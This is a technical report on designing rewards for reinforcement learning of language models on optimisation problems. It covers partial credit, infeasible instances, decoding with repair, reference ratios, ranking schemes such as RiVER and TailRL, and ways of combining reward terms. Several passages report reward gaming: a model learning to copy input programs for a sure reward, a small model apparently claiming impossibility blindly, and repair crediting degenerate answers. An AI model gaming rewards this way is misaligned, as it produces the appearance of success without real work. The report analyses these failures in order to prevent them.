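With the optimality reward withheld, any feasible answer scores higher than any infeasible one, because it earns the weight of every constraint. Partial credit does not guarantee this in general. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) discusses reasoning tasks in which a model earns credit for each intermediate point it reaches. A failed attempt that passes many points can then earn more than a successful one that takes another path. To prevent this, the paper gives full credit for earlier points once the model reaches a later one that makes them obsolete, so the best strategy under partial credit is also the best under a reward for success alone.

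Even when success pays the most, partial credit can slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. A common answer with a mediocre reward can therefore gain faster than a rare answer with a high one.

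Suppose a model produces an overloaded plan 30% of the time, a good feasible plan 1% of the time, and unreadable text otherwise. If the rewards are 0.4, 1.9 and 0, the average is 0.139. The overloaded plan's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.261 = 0.078 and the feasible plan's at 0.01 × 1.761 = 0.018, so training initially favours the overloaded plan by more than four to one. Without partial credit, the overloaded plan would gain nothing. Shang and colleagues prove that favouring mediocre answers in this way can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show, in settings with verifiable rewards, that partial credit can hurt when the starting model is noticeably more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. The proof covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, so it does not establish how often large language models stall this way.

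Partial credit is most useful when the model almost never produces a feasible answer, because an all-or-nothing reward then has almost nothing to reinforce, but the trap is also most dangerous then. A better starting point reduces both problems. Jiang and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a model that already gave feasible answers to more than half of the instances of every problem, and Li and colleagues began with easier instances. Neither team reports a direct comparison of partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward, so the choice between them rests mostly on theory.

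### Instances with no feasible solution

Some problems always have a feasible solution. In the knapsack problem, the knapsack can stay empty, and in the travelling salesman problem, any ordering of the cities is a valid tour. Other problems, such as colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ, may have none. If a reward penalises every answer that isn't a valid solution, a model given a map that can't be coloured this way gets the same penalty for correctly saying that no colouring exists as for giving an invalid one.

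Rewarding a correct claim that no solution exists is harder than rewarding a solution. A checker can verify a map colouring by looking at each border once, but many problems have no known short proof that an instance is unsolvable. The designer therefore usually has to find out in advance whether each training instance is solvable and store the answer as a label, which the checker compares with the model's claim.

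Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built such instances for several kinds of puzzle. For the game of making 24 from a few numbers, they searched all possible expressions with exact fractions. For routes through a graph, they used a logic solver. To make a maze unsolvable, they found a junction shared by every valid path, blocked it, and confirmed by search that no path remained. Their reward has these values:

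| Instance | Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | correct solution | +1 |
| Solvable | wrong solution | 0 |
| Solvable | claims it is unsolvable | −0.5 |
| Unsolvable | claims it is unsolvable | +1 |

The model can also declare that a problem is beyond its ability. This increases its reward only if the share of correct answers among its rollouts for that problem is below a target.

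After training, a model with 4 billion parameters recognised 87.5% of unsolvable instances, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of solvable ones, up from 43.4%. Peng and colleagues found that without unsolvable examples in training, the model did not learn to detect unsolvable instances, and adding the penalty for false claims made it stop refusing altogether. With both the examples and the penalty, it detected slightly fewer unsolvable instances than with the examples alone, but solved more of the solvable ones.

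The penalty does not fully remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a model cannot tell the two kinds of instance apart, and a wrong solution to an unsolvable instance earns 0. If a fraction $p$ of instances is unsolvable and the model solves a fraction $s$ of the rest, the average rewards are

$$\text{always claim: } p - 0.5(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{always attempt: } (1-p)\,s$$

In the training set, 289 of 637 instances were unsolvable, so $p$ is about 0.45. Always claiming impossibility earns 0.18 on average, which is more than attempting every instance unless the model solves at least a third of the solvable ones. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters may have learned this strategy. It solved none of the easy mazes before or after training, while its detection of unsolvable ones rose from 85.6% to 95.2%. With this mixture, a penalty of 1 would have given blind claims a negative average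 reward, though it would also discourage correct claims that the model is unsure of.

*Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) uses supervised training instead of a reward. It mainly studies minor embedding, a preparatory step for quantum annealers, a type of quantum computer. Minor embedding maps each variable of a problem to a connected chain of qubits, the machine's hardware units. Chains must not overlap, and variables that interact need linked chains. When chain length is limited, some problems don't fit the machine.

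Simple counting can prove that some instances are infeasible. If a qubit has at most $\Delta$ connections, a chain of $L$ qubits has at most $L(\Delta - 2) + 2$ connections to the outside, because the links within the chain use up the rest. With six connections per qubit and chains of up to three qubits, an instance is infeasible if any variable interacts with more than 14 others. The team screened instances with such tests and passed the rest to an exact solver. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labelled instances, about half of them infeasible, to write either an embedding or a statement that none exists.

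The model judged feasibility correctly on 98.5% of test instances, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 was strongly biased towards answering "impossible". On the team's second problem, colouring graphs with three colours, it was right on 99.8% of infeasible instances but only 5.9% of feasible ones.

However, these figures count a correct claim about feasibility even if the accompanying solution is invalid. The trained model recognised 98% of the feasible embedding instances but gave valid embeddings for only 11.2%. With eight attempts per instance, the figures were 100% and 23.4%. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode recognised only 55% of the feasible instances but gave valid embeddings for 31.2%. The trained model may partly have learned to recognise typical features of infeasible instances, such as too many connections. Its accuracy on infeasible embedding instances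 fell from 99.8% to 75.6% when the test instances came from a different distribution.

Rewarding the yes-or-no claim alone would therefore have given the model nearly the maximum reward even though most of its embeddings were invalid. Peng and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the model on a solvable instance only when its solution is correct. Where an impossibility has a short proof, as with the connection count, the reward could also require that proof.

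The invalid embeddings were still useful as starting points for local search. Wang and colleagues passed them to a program that changes one variable at a time to reduce the violations. The program found a valid embedding within 30 seconds in 91.4% of cases when it started from the best of the model's eight attempts, compared with 87.2% when it started from a random point.

### Guaranteeing feasibility outside the reward

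A feasibility reward makes valid answers more likely but cannot guarantee them. Sampling several answers and keeping a valid one helps less than it would if failures were independent. Jiang and colleagues' trained model gave a feasible independent set 83% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would almost never all fail, but in their test 6% of instances still had no feasible answer after eight, evidently because failures cluster on hard instances.

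In *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) enforce feasibility with code instead. Their system, FALCON, uses grammar-constrained decoding to control the output format and a repair step to fix any broken constraints.

The grammar describes every text that the parser can read. For a tour, the text consists of the word "Route", an opening bracket, city numbers separated by commas, a closing bracket and the stated length. Before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero. With ten cities, the model cannot write city 12 or omit the closing bracket, and the parser can read any answer the model finishes. However, the grammar does not track which cities have already appeared, so [3, 3, 3] is still possible.

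A stricter mask can also enforce some of the constraints, for example by blocking cities that the tour has already visited. Jiang and colleagues compared their model with a neural solver that blocks every choice that would make the answer infeasible. The solver's answers were always feasible, but its independent sets were on average 13.0% smaller than the best known ones, compared with 0.4% for their model. The two differ in other ways, so the mask may not be the cause. Masking also requires a program that can detect a dead end before the model reaches it, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

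FALCON leaves the remaining constraints to a repair procedure that runs on the finished answer. Each problem has its own:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | delete repeated cities, then insert each missing city where it adds the least distance |
| Orienteering | remove the places with the lowest prize per unit of added distance until the route fits |
| Vehicle routing | insert missing customers, then split overloaded routes |
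| Independent set | while two chosen vertices share an edge, remove the one with more such edges |

In the infeasible set [0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8] from the earlier example, vertices 2 and 6 share an edge and have one conflict each, so the procedure can remove either. Either choice leaves a feasible set of six vertices, the largest possible for this graph.

Liu and colleagues also prove that every repaired answer is feasible, but the proof assumes that the repair procedure always returns a feasible solution. Their published procedure for vehicle routing does not meet this assumption, because it has no step for removing a customer who appears in two routes. As written, it would also add every customer to every route, because it applies the travelling-salesman repair to each route. The code they ran may well differ, since they report feasible answers throughout.

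In tests on the same seven problems that Jiang and colleagues used, FALCON gave feasible answers to every instance, even with one sample per instance, mostly because of repair. On vehicle routing, a model with only supervised training gave feasible answers 59% of the time. Adding repair raised this to 100%, with an average optimality gap of 5.7%. Jiang and colleagues' reinforcement learning reached 80% with a gap of 8.3% from a single sample, so a short repair program was more effective on this problem than training with a feasibility reward. Without the grammar, all answers to the two problems tested were still feasible and the gaps were only slightly larger, probably because supervised training had already taught the layout.

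Repair takes less than 0.5% of the total computing time. About 3% of answers needed it in travelling salesman and flow-shop scheduling, and up to 18.5% in the most constrained problems. FALCON also draws more samples for harder instances, which takes much longer than repair, although the reported times are inconsistent. The main comparison gives 6.3 seconds per instance, while a separate test of the sampling method gives an average of 20.3 seconds. The larger burden is probably human effort, because somebody has to write and test a grammar and a repair procedure for every new problem. For some problems, such as minor embedding, finding any feasible solution is NP-hard, so a fast repair that always works is unlikely to exist.

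### What is left for the reward to teach

When infeasible answers can be repaired, training can focus on solution quality. Liu and colleagues sample several answers to each instance, discard the infeasible ones, and train the model to prefer the best remaining answer over each of the others, giving more weight to larger differences in objective value. Their method has no feasibility term, yet between 81% and 97% of the trained model's answers were feasible before repair, depending on the problem. Training on feasible answers may have been enough to make them more common.

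Repair makes it harder to tell how much the model contributes. If a model lists a single city, the travelling-salesman procedure inserts all the others and returns a complete tour. If it lists every vertex of a graph, the independent-set procedure deletes vertices until a valid set remains. Both procedures are simple heuristics that can give respectable solutions without the model's help. Liu and colleagues tested their system without repair, but they did not test repair alone, which would have shown how much of the solution quality comes from the procedure.

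Repair raises the same issue during reinforcement learning. Scoring the repaired answer gives every readable rollout a meaningful quality score, even when no rollout in the group is feasible. But it also credits the model for improvements made by the repair procedure, so the model could get a high reward by listing every vertex. Scoring the original answer avoids this, but the reward then needs a feasibility term again.

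## The optimality term

Once an answer passes the constraint check, the verifier computes its objective value, such as the total value of a packing or the length of a tour. The optimality term turns that value into a reward. Methods for doing this differ in how much a small improvement raises the reward and in whether they require a good solution to every training instance in advance.

### Five ways to score a packing

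The table shows the rewards that five conversions give to the three feasible packings from the knapsack example, whose values are 26, 25 and 4. The rewards were calculated for this report, with the true optimum of 26 as the reference value.

| Conversion | What it needs | A (26) | B (25) | C (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the reference | a reference value | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 1/(1 + gap) | a reference value | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
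| Threshold at 90% of the reference | a reference value and a cut-off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw score | nothing further | 26 | 25 | 4 |
| Rank within the group | other answers to the same instance | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The Forge reward is the ratio. The second formula, which Jiang and colleagues use for costs, equals the ratio when a cost is minimised but not when a value is maximised. For maximisation, the gap cannot exceed 1, so the second formula never gives a reward below 0.5, and an empty knapsack receives half the maximum. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by using the plain ratio for maximisation problems.

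A threshold gives A and B the same reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that once a rollout clears the threshold, improving it doesn't increase the reward, so a trained model can do well at that level and still be poor at higher ones. A threshold also leaves some groups with no training signal, because all their rollouts receive the same reward. Lin and colleagues show that the probability of this is $\sum_z p_z^G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group and $p_z$ is the probability that a rollout receives reward $z$. With groups of 16, this happens to 19% of groups when 90% of answers clear the threshold, and to 85% when 99% do.

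Raw scores need no reference. They suit a model that works on one problem at a time, because every score is on the same scale. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately on each of several open problems, with rewards such as the inverse of a program's running time. Raw scores work poorly across many instances of different sizes, because their scales can differ.

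Ranking needs no reference either. *GOPO* (2026), a method for tasks that no program can check, spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer in a group to −2 for the worst. In a group of A, B and C, packing B would get an advantage of 0. Standard GRPO would give A, B and C advantages of 0.76, 0.66 and −1.41, so it would reward B almost as much as A. Even spacing gives the 1-unit gap in value between A and B the same weight as the 21-unit gap between B and C.

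### When the reference value is wrong

In their knapsack example, Li and colleagues give as optimal a packing that is one unit short of the true optimum, so the best packing would have a ratio above the stated maximum of 1. The mistake seems to come from a heuristic. A common one for knapsack adds items in descending order of value per unit of weight. Here it takes items 2, 3 and 0, which leaves 2 units of capacity, too little for item 1.

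The set-cover example in the same paper has a larger error. The task is to cover the numbers 0 to 5 with as few of the given sets as possible, and the published minimum uses three sets. Two of the three, {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, cover all six numbers, so an answer using only those two would have a ratio of 3/2 = 1.5.

These examples are small, but models also beat the references on the full benchmark. In the results Li and colleagues published with Forge, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave feasible answers to 97.0% of meeting-scheduling instances and had a quality ratio of 97.5%. Infeasible answers count as zero, so its feasible schedules must have been slightly better than the reference on average.

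A heuristic's value comes from an actual solution, so if the checker works, it can be worse than the optimum but never better. A designer can instead use a bound, a value that no solution can exceed. For the knapsack, an easily computed bound is 27.5, the best value possible if fractions of items were allowed. With 27.5 as the reference, the best real packing has a ratio of 0.95, so the model can never reach 1.

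Under GRPO, a weak reference often does no harm. It multiplies every ratio for an instance by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as long as all the answers in the group are feasible. With a reference of 25 instead of 26, packings A, B and C still get advantages of 0.76, 0.66 and −1.41. The factor doesn't cancel when the group also contains infeasible answers, because their penalty stays fixed at −1.5 while the rewards for quality change. A reference at half the optimum, for example, would double those rewards.

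How the code handles a better-than-reference answer matters more. If a designer caps the ratio at 1 to keep it in the stated range, A and B get the same reward with a reference of 25, so there is no extra reward for finding the better packing. If the code computes the gap as an absolute distance, A has a gap of 0.04 and gets 0.96, while B gets 1.00, so training favours the worse packing. A check that the value equals the reference would mark A as wrong. An uncapped ratio avoids these problems, although it falls outside the stated range.

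### How ratios flatten differences

On some tasks, a model can reach a ratio of 0.5 with almost no skill. In balanced bisection, the model splits the vertices of a network into two equal sets and tries to minimise the total weight of the edges between them. The paper's example has four vertices, which allow only three splits, with cut weights of 5, 8 and 9. Their ratios are 1.00, 0.63 and 0.56, so even the worst split gets more than half the maximum.

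The benchmark instances have about 50 vertices. A random balanced split of 50 vertices separates the ends of any given edge with probability 25/49, so on average it cuts 51% of the total weight. The random split's ratio also depends on how much the reference cuts, which the paper does not report, but the models' scores suggest the ratio is about a half. OpenAI's o3 gave feasible answers to every instance and scored 51.4%, GPT-4o scored 53.0%, and the feasible answers of the much smaller InternLM3-8B averaged 50%. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if they were optimising. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 77.1% in its reasoning mode, so better splits exist.

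Training with the Forge reward raised the model's score on this task from 34.0% to 53.8%. Most of the gain came from feasibility, which rose from 67% to 99%. The average ratio of its feasible answers rose only from about 51% to 54%.

Ratios also change when a constant is added to the objective. Suppose the knapsack already held a compulsory item worth 100. The three packings would then be worth 126, 125 and 104, with ratios of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.83. The model faces the same choice as before, but the ratio for the nearly empty knapsack has risen from 0.15 to 0.83. A designer could correct for this by measuring how much of the gap between a naive solution and the reference an answer closes, but this requires computing a second value for each instance.

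In mathematics, even a record-breaking result may barely change the reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known upper bound in Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Their reward was proportional to the inverse of the bound, so it rose by only 0.013%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify such differences, but a single failed answer in the group makes the standard deviation large and shrinks them again.

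### Scale dominance and frequency dominance

Lin and colleagues propose RiVER (Ranking-induced VERifiable framework), a method that uses no reference values. They train on 12 tasks from the heuristic contests of AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Nobody knows the best possible scores for these tasks. The model writes a program, and the verifier runs it on 10 hidden instances of the task, checking that each output is valid and computing its score. Each group contains 16 programs.

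The obvious reward is a program's average score over the hidden instances. Lin and colleagues identify two problems with it. The first, which they call scale dominance, is that instances with large scores decide the average. Suppose program P scores 60 on each of nine small instances and program Q scores 40, while on one large instance P scores 9,000 and Q scores 9,300. P is 50% better on nine instances and 3% worse on the tenth, yet its average is 954 and Q's is 966. GRPO's normalisation cannot fix this because it uses only the averages.

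Frequency dominance arises because GRPO gives an advantage to each rollout separately, so a common strategy collects many advantages. Let the best program $x$ appear once and a weaker strategy $y$ appear $n_y$ times, with an average advantage of $\bar{A}_y$. The weaker strategy receives the larger total push whenever

$$n_y \bar{A}_y > A_x$$

If one program in a group of 16 scores 100, ten variants of a familiar heuristic score 80, and five programs fail and score 0, the best program's advantage is 1.14 and each variant's is 0.62. The ten variants' advantages add up to 6.21, more than five times the best program's. Partial credit for constraints can favour a common, slightly infeasible answer over a rare feasible one in the same way.

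### Ranking each instance and separating the winner

RiVER removes scale dominance by ranking the programs on each hidden instance separately. In the example, P beats Q on nine out of ten instances, and the size of the numbers no longer matters. Tied programs all get the midrank, which is the average of the places they occupy. Ten programs tied for places 2 to 11 all get rank 6.5, so copying a solution does not give every copy rank 2.

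The ranks then go through a formula that sets the winner apart. For program $i$ on instance $m$, with rank $r_{i,m}$ in a group of $G$ programs, the reward is

$$s_{i,m} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is invalid} \\ 1 & \text{if it is valid and } r_{i,m} = 1 \\ \max\left(-0.5,\ \min\left(0.5,\ 0.5 - \dfrac{r_{i,m}-2}{G-3}\right)\right) & \text{if it is valid but not the sole winner} \end{cases}$$

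The maximum and minimum in the last line keep the reward between −0.5 and 0.5. A sole winner gets 1, the runner-up 0.5 and the worst valid program −0.5, with the others spaced evenly in between. If two programs tie for first place, both have rank 1.5 and get 0.5. When the five knapsack answers are treated as one group, A gets 1, B gets 0.5, C gets 0, and the infeasible and unreadable answers get −1 each.

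RiVER averages these rewards over the hidden instances and uses the result directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its spread. When every program in a group fails, the update therefore still makes all of them less likely, whereas standard GRPO would get no training signal from that group.

The formula reduces frequency dominance but does not eliminate it. In the group of 16, the winner gets 1 and the ten variants of the common heuristic get about 0.15 each. Together the variants get 1.54, about one and a half times as much as the winner.

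### What RiVER achieved

Lin and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, and tested them on ALE-Bench, a set of AtCoder heuristic contests that does not overlap with the training tasks. They also tested them on two versions of LiveCodeBench and on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). In all three of these test sets, a program either passes all the tests or fails. The pass/fail columns in this table give the average change across the three, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

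| Training signal | Qwen: ALE rating | Qwen: pass/fail | GLM: ALE rating | GLM: pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 845 | – | 805 | – |
| Raw average scores | 903 | +0.2 | 886 | +1.9 |
| Raw scores, weighted towards high ones | 904 | +0.2 | 916 | +1.4 |
| 1 for the best raw average, 0 for the rest | 926 | −0.1 | 915 | +2.2 |
| Scores normalised within each instance | 935 | −0.4 | 929 | +1.9 |
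| Evenly spaced ranks within each instance | 960 | −0.1 | 931 | +1.1 |
| RiVER | 987 | +2.4 | 962 | +3.5 |

RiVER had the highest ALE rating with both models. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.3% on the older version of LiveCodeBench, from 49.2% to 51.4% on the newer one and from 40.4% to 43.3% on USACO. Surprisingly, training on twelve tasks without known solutions improved the model on problems with exact answers. The trained models are still weak contestants, since about 78% of human participants have a rating above 987.

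Lin and colleagues conclude that training on raw scores improves contest ratings but not performance on exact-answer problems. That holds for Qwen3-8B, but with GLM-Z1-9B, training on raw scores also raised pass/fail accuracy by 1.9 points, more than half of RiVER's gain. The published table has no error bars, and gaps of one or two points between methods could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

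The model's programs for one training task show what it learned. The task is to join 300 moving points into 10 groups of 30 at the lowest total cost, where joining distant points costs more. Before training, Qwen3-8B's best program grouped the points by their number in the list, ignoring their positions. After training on raw scores, its best program picked a starting point and added the 29 points nearest to it. After training with RiVER, it repeatedly added the point nearest to any member of the group so far, which gives more compact groups. Both programs written after training made all their connections at the start, so neither used the points' movement.

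### What ranking discards

A rank gives the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. A program that halves the cost gets the same reward of 1 as one that beats the runner-up by a hundredth of a percent. If the scores contain measurement noise, as running times do, a program can earn the winner's bonus through a lucky measurement. Ranks also don't show how good a group is overall. If every packing in a group held a single item, the one with item 3, worth 11, would get the full reward.

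Normalising scores within each instance also removes scale dominance, but it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Replacing normalised scores with evenly spaced ranks raised the ALE rating by 25 points for Qwen3-8B and by only 2 for GLM-Z1-9B, so discarding the sizes did no visible harm on these tasks. Comparing programs on the same instance therefore seems to account for much of the benefit. Setting the winner apart added another 27 and 31 points, respectively. Lin and colleagues did not combine a winner's bonus with normalised scores. That combination might have worked as well as RiVER or better.

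Ranking can also penalise good answers. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that a valid solution can get a negative advantage just because it ranks low in a strong group. For example, in a group with three copies of packing A and one of packing B, training would make B less likely, though B is within 4% of the optimum. Standard GRPO would also give B a negative advantage. For tasks with known answers, the paper adds the rank as a small, bounded correction to a right-or-wrong score. RiVER instead limits the damage by keeping every valid output above every invalid one.

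The case for ranking is weaker for tasks with trustworthy reference values, because a ratio to a reference already puts instances of different sizes on a common scale. Li and colleagues got better solutions from their graded ratio than from a pass/fail reward. Ranking is most attractive when no decent reference exists or the score's scale is arbitrary.

### Rewarding the best rollout instead of the average

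Ordinary training raises the average reward. For optimisation problems, the user often needs the best of many answers instead, because the verifier can quickly compare a hundred and keep the best one. A model that usually writes mediocre solutions but occasionally an excellent one may then be more useful than one that is reliably decent.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) directly optimises the expected best reward among $k$ rollouts, using an unbiased estimate of its gradient that it derives. It finds that continuous rewards are crucial to the method. A designer still has to choose $k$ in advance.

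Yuksekgonul and colleagues use an exponential weighting. A rollout with reward $R$ gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathrm{mean}(e^{\beta R})} - 1$$

apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With ratio rewards for packings A, B and C and $\beta = 2$, the advantages are 0.42, 0.32 and −0.74, much like ordinary training. With $\beta = 50$ they are 1.62, −0.62 and −1.00, so the update favours only the best packing. No single $\beta$ worked well throughout: a large value made early training unstable, and a small one lost the signal later, when improvements became tiny. The method therefore adjusts $\beta$ automatically.

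On a GPU programming task, the best program from this method ran in 1,203 microseconds, compared with 1,484 for a constant $\beta$ of 2 and 1,986 for training on the average reward. The best human entry took 1,371. All three training runs also reused good earlier programs as starting points for new attempts. Without reuse, exponential weighting reached 5,274 microseconds and average-reward training 5,329, so the objective made almost no difference on its own. Lin and colleagues also tested exponential weighting on raw scores. It improved on plain raw scores by 30 rating points for GLM-Z1-9B but by only 1 for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because an exponential is even more sensitive than an average to badly scaled scores.

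Ramasubramanian and colleagues try to favour rare, high rewards without discarding the size of an improvement. Their method, TailRL, treats every reward level as a threshold. At each level, it divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts that exceed it. For $N$ rollouts sorted from the lowest reward $r_{(1)}$ to the highest $r_{(N)}$, the weights are

$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{N-i+1}$$

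starting from $\omega_{(0)} = 0$ and $r_{(0)} = 0$. Subtracting the average weight gives the advantages. If the two unusable knapsack answers count as 0, the weights are 0.05 for C, 0.46 for B and 0.49 for A. Packing A keeps all the credit for the levels above B, but those levels are narrow, so its lead stays small. A rank-based reward would have exaggerated it.

TailRL also counters frequency dominance because it splits credit among copies. In the group of 16, with scores divided by 100, the winner's advantage is 0.21 and the combined advantage of the ten variants of the common heuristic is 0.10, about half as much. Their combined advantage is one and a half times the winner's under RiVER and more than five times the winner's under standard GRPO.

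The clearest test trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow programs so that they ran faster. The reward was the speed-up for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, so copying the input reliably earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of rewrites were both correct and faster. With GRPO and a close relative of it, RLOO, the model learned to copy the input, and even the best of 1,024 attempts gave no speed-up. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 was 7.7 times as fast on average. Individual programs were less often correct, but the mean reward during training reached 2.92. GRPO did worse even on mean reward, which it is meant to maximise, because the model learned to copy before it had produced enough correct, faster programs. TailRL's advantage depends on how often the untrained model already succeeds. On a maze task, the methods performed similarly when that model found shortest paths fairly often,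 and TailRL did better only when it rarely found them.

None of these methods accounts for the best reward so far, which matters when only the best of several attempts counts. According to *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best strategy for an attempt depends on both that reward and the reward collected in the current attempt. A model that has already found the packing worth 25 can try an unusual one next without lowering its best result, while a model with no feasible packing yet should try one that is likely to be feasible. Independent rollouts cannot adapt like this because the model writes each one without knowing how the others turned out.

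## Combining the terms into one score

Training needs one number per rollout, so the designer has to merge the format, feasibility and optimality terms. The formula determines whether a high objective value can make up for a broken constraint, and how much risk of an infeasible answer is worth taking for a better solution.

### Four constructions

Let $F$ be 1 if the verifier can read the answer and 0 if it cannot. Let $C$ be 1 if the solution is feasible and 0 if it is not, and let $Q$ be its quality ratio, computed for any readable answer. A weighted sum adds the three:

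$$R = w_F F + w_C C + w_Q Q$$

Conditioning, or gating, counts one term only when another has reached a set level. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, describe it for any two rewards. If the first reward, $r_1$, is to count only when the second, $r_2$, reaches a threshold $t$, the total includes

$$\tilde{r}_1 = r_1 \times \mathbf{1}[\,r_2 \ge t\,]$$

where the last factor is 1 when the second reward reaches the threshold and 0 when it does not.

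For an optimisation problem, the obvious approach is to count quality only when the solution is feasible, which changes the sum to $w_F F + C(w_C + w_Q Q)$.

A product, $R = F \times C \times Q$, falls to zero as soon as one term does.

Strict priority means that any feasible answer beats any infeasible one, whatever their objective values. One formula that guarantees this within a group of rollouts is

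$$R = \begin{cases} Q & \text{if the solution is feasible} \\ Q_{\min} - v & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest quality among the group's feasible answers and $v$ is the size of the violation, always above zero.

The table applies all four to the knapsack answers, with every weight set to 1. The scores are original calculations. Answer D is 10% over capacity, so its $v$ is 0.1, and the unreadable answer E gets an assumed $v$ of 1.

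| Answer | Weighted sum | Conditioning | Product | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: best packing | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: one unit short of the best | 2.96 | 2.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| C: item 0 alone | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D: overfull | 2.15 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| E: unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |

Under the weighted sum, the overfull knapsack ties with the nearly empty one because its extra value exactly offsets the feasibility reward it loses. With a slightly smaller feasibility weight, the overfull knapsack would score higher. The product avoids this, but it gives D and E the same score, so a model that can't yet find a feasible packing gets no reward for learning the format. An empty knapsack, which is feasible, would also get zero.

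Multiplying the terms is safe only when the feasibility term $C$ is all or nothing. If $C$ were the share of constraints satisfied, an answer that met half of them and matched the reference would score 0.5, while a feasible answer with a ratio of 0.4 would score 0.4.

In Forge, Li and colleagues mix two of these constructions, adding the format term but conditioning quality on feasibility.

### When a sum acts like strict priority

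A sum puts feasible answers first if the lowest total any feasible answer can get is higher than the highest total any infeasible one can get:

$$\min_{\text{feasible}} R \;>\; \max_{\text{infeasible}} R$$

A weighted sum can score an infeasible answer above a feasible one. If both answers are readable, they get the same format score, so only the feasibility and quality terms affect their ranking. From those terms, the worst feasible answer gets little more than $w_C$, while the best infeasible one gets $w_Q$ times the highest quality ratio that breaking the constraints can produce. In the knapsack example that ratio is 1.15, so when $w_Q$ is 1, $w_C$ must be at least 1.15 to keep infeasible answers from scoring higher. On a larger instance, taking every item could be worth several times the optimum, so no fixed weight is safe for all instances. Counting quality only for feasible answers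 removes the problem.

Forge meets the condition for answers in the correct layout. A feasible answer gets more than 1 and an infeasible one gets −0.5, a gap of more than 1.5. The condition can fail if the verifier also scores answers with layout errors. A feasible knapsack answer that selects only item 0 and omits the reasoning tags would then get −1 + 0.15 = −0.85, less than the −0.5 for an overfull knapsack in the correct layout. Raising the infeasibility penalty from 1.5 to 2 would fix this.

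In Jiang and colleagues' reward for orienteering, a feasible route gets 1 plus its prize ratio. A route whose only fault is exceeding the distance limit gets 0.5 of the feasibility reward, and one whose only fault is starting in the wrong place gets 0.9. If infeasible routes get no prize reward, as the paper says in one place, the condition holds by a margin of only 0.1.

If illegal routes keep their prize ratio, as the published formula implies, the condition fails because they can outscore legal ones. The distance limits in the training data are between 50% and 70% of the length of a quick tour of all the places. Suppose the best legal route collects 80% of the prizes. A route that ignores the limit and visits everything then has a ratio of 1.25 and a total of 1.75, which beats every legal route with a ratio below 0.75. If the limit put more than a third of the prizes out of reach, this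 route would beat even the best legal one. A route that starts in the wrong place can outscore a legal route if its prize ratio is only a little over 0.1 higher.

### Penalty methods and feasibility-first rules

Constrained optimisation had this problem long before language models. A penalty method replaces a constrained problem with an unconstrained one by subtracting a multiple of the violation from the objective:

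$$\text{maximise } f(x) - \mu\, v(x)$$

If $\mu$ is too small, the best-scoring point breaks the constraints. If it is too large, the penalty for violations dominates the search, which then works poorly near the constraint boundary, where good solutions often are. Finding a workable value usually takes trial and error for each problem.

Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way around this for genetic algorithms in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (2000). These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly pick the better of two. Deb's rules say which one that is:

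- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The objective value of an infeasible candidate never affects its score, so nobody has to decide how much objective value a unit of violation is worth. The strict-priority formula above is Deb's, rewritten for maximisation. RiVER follows Deb's first two rules but gives all invalid outputs the same score.

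Deb's method uses only which of two candidates is better. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference in reward, because it changes the probability of each kind of answer according to its average reward. Two rewards can therefore both satisfy the priority condition and still train very different behaviour.

### How the penalty sets the model's caution

Suppose a model can give a safe answer, which is always feasible and has quality $s$, or an ambitious one, which has a higher quality $a$ but is feasible only with probability $p$. An infeasible answer costs a penalty $P$. The ambitious answer has the higher average reward when

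$$pa - (1-p)P > s$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives the break-even probability:

$$p > \frac{s+P}{a+P}$$

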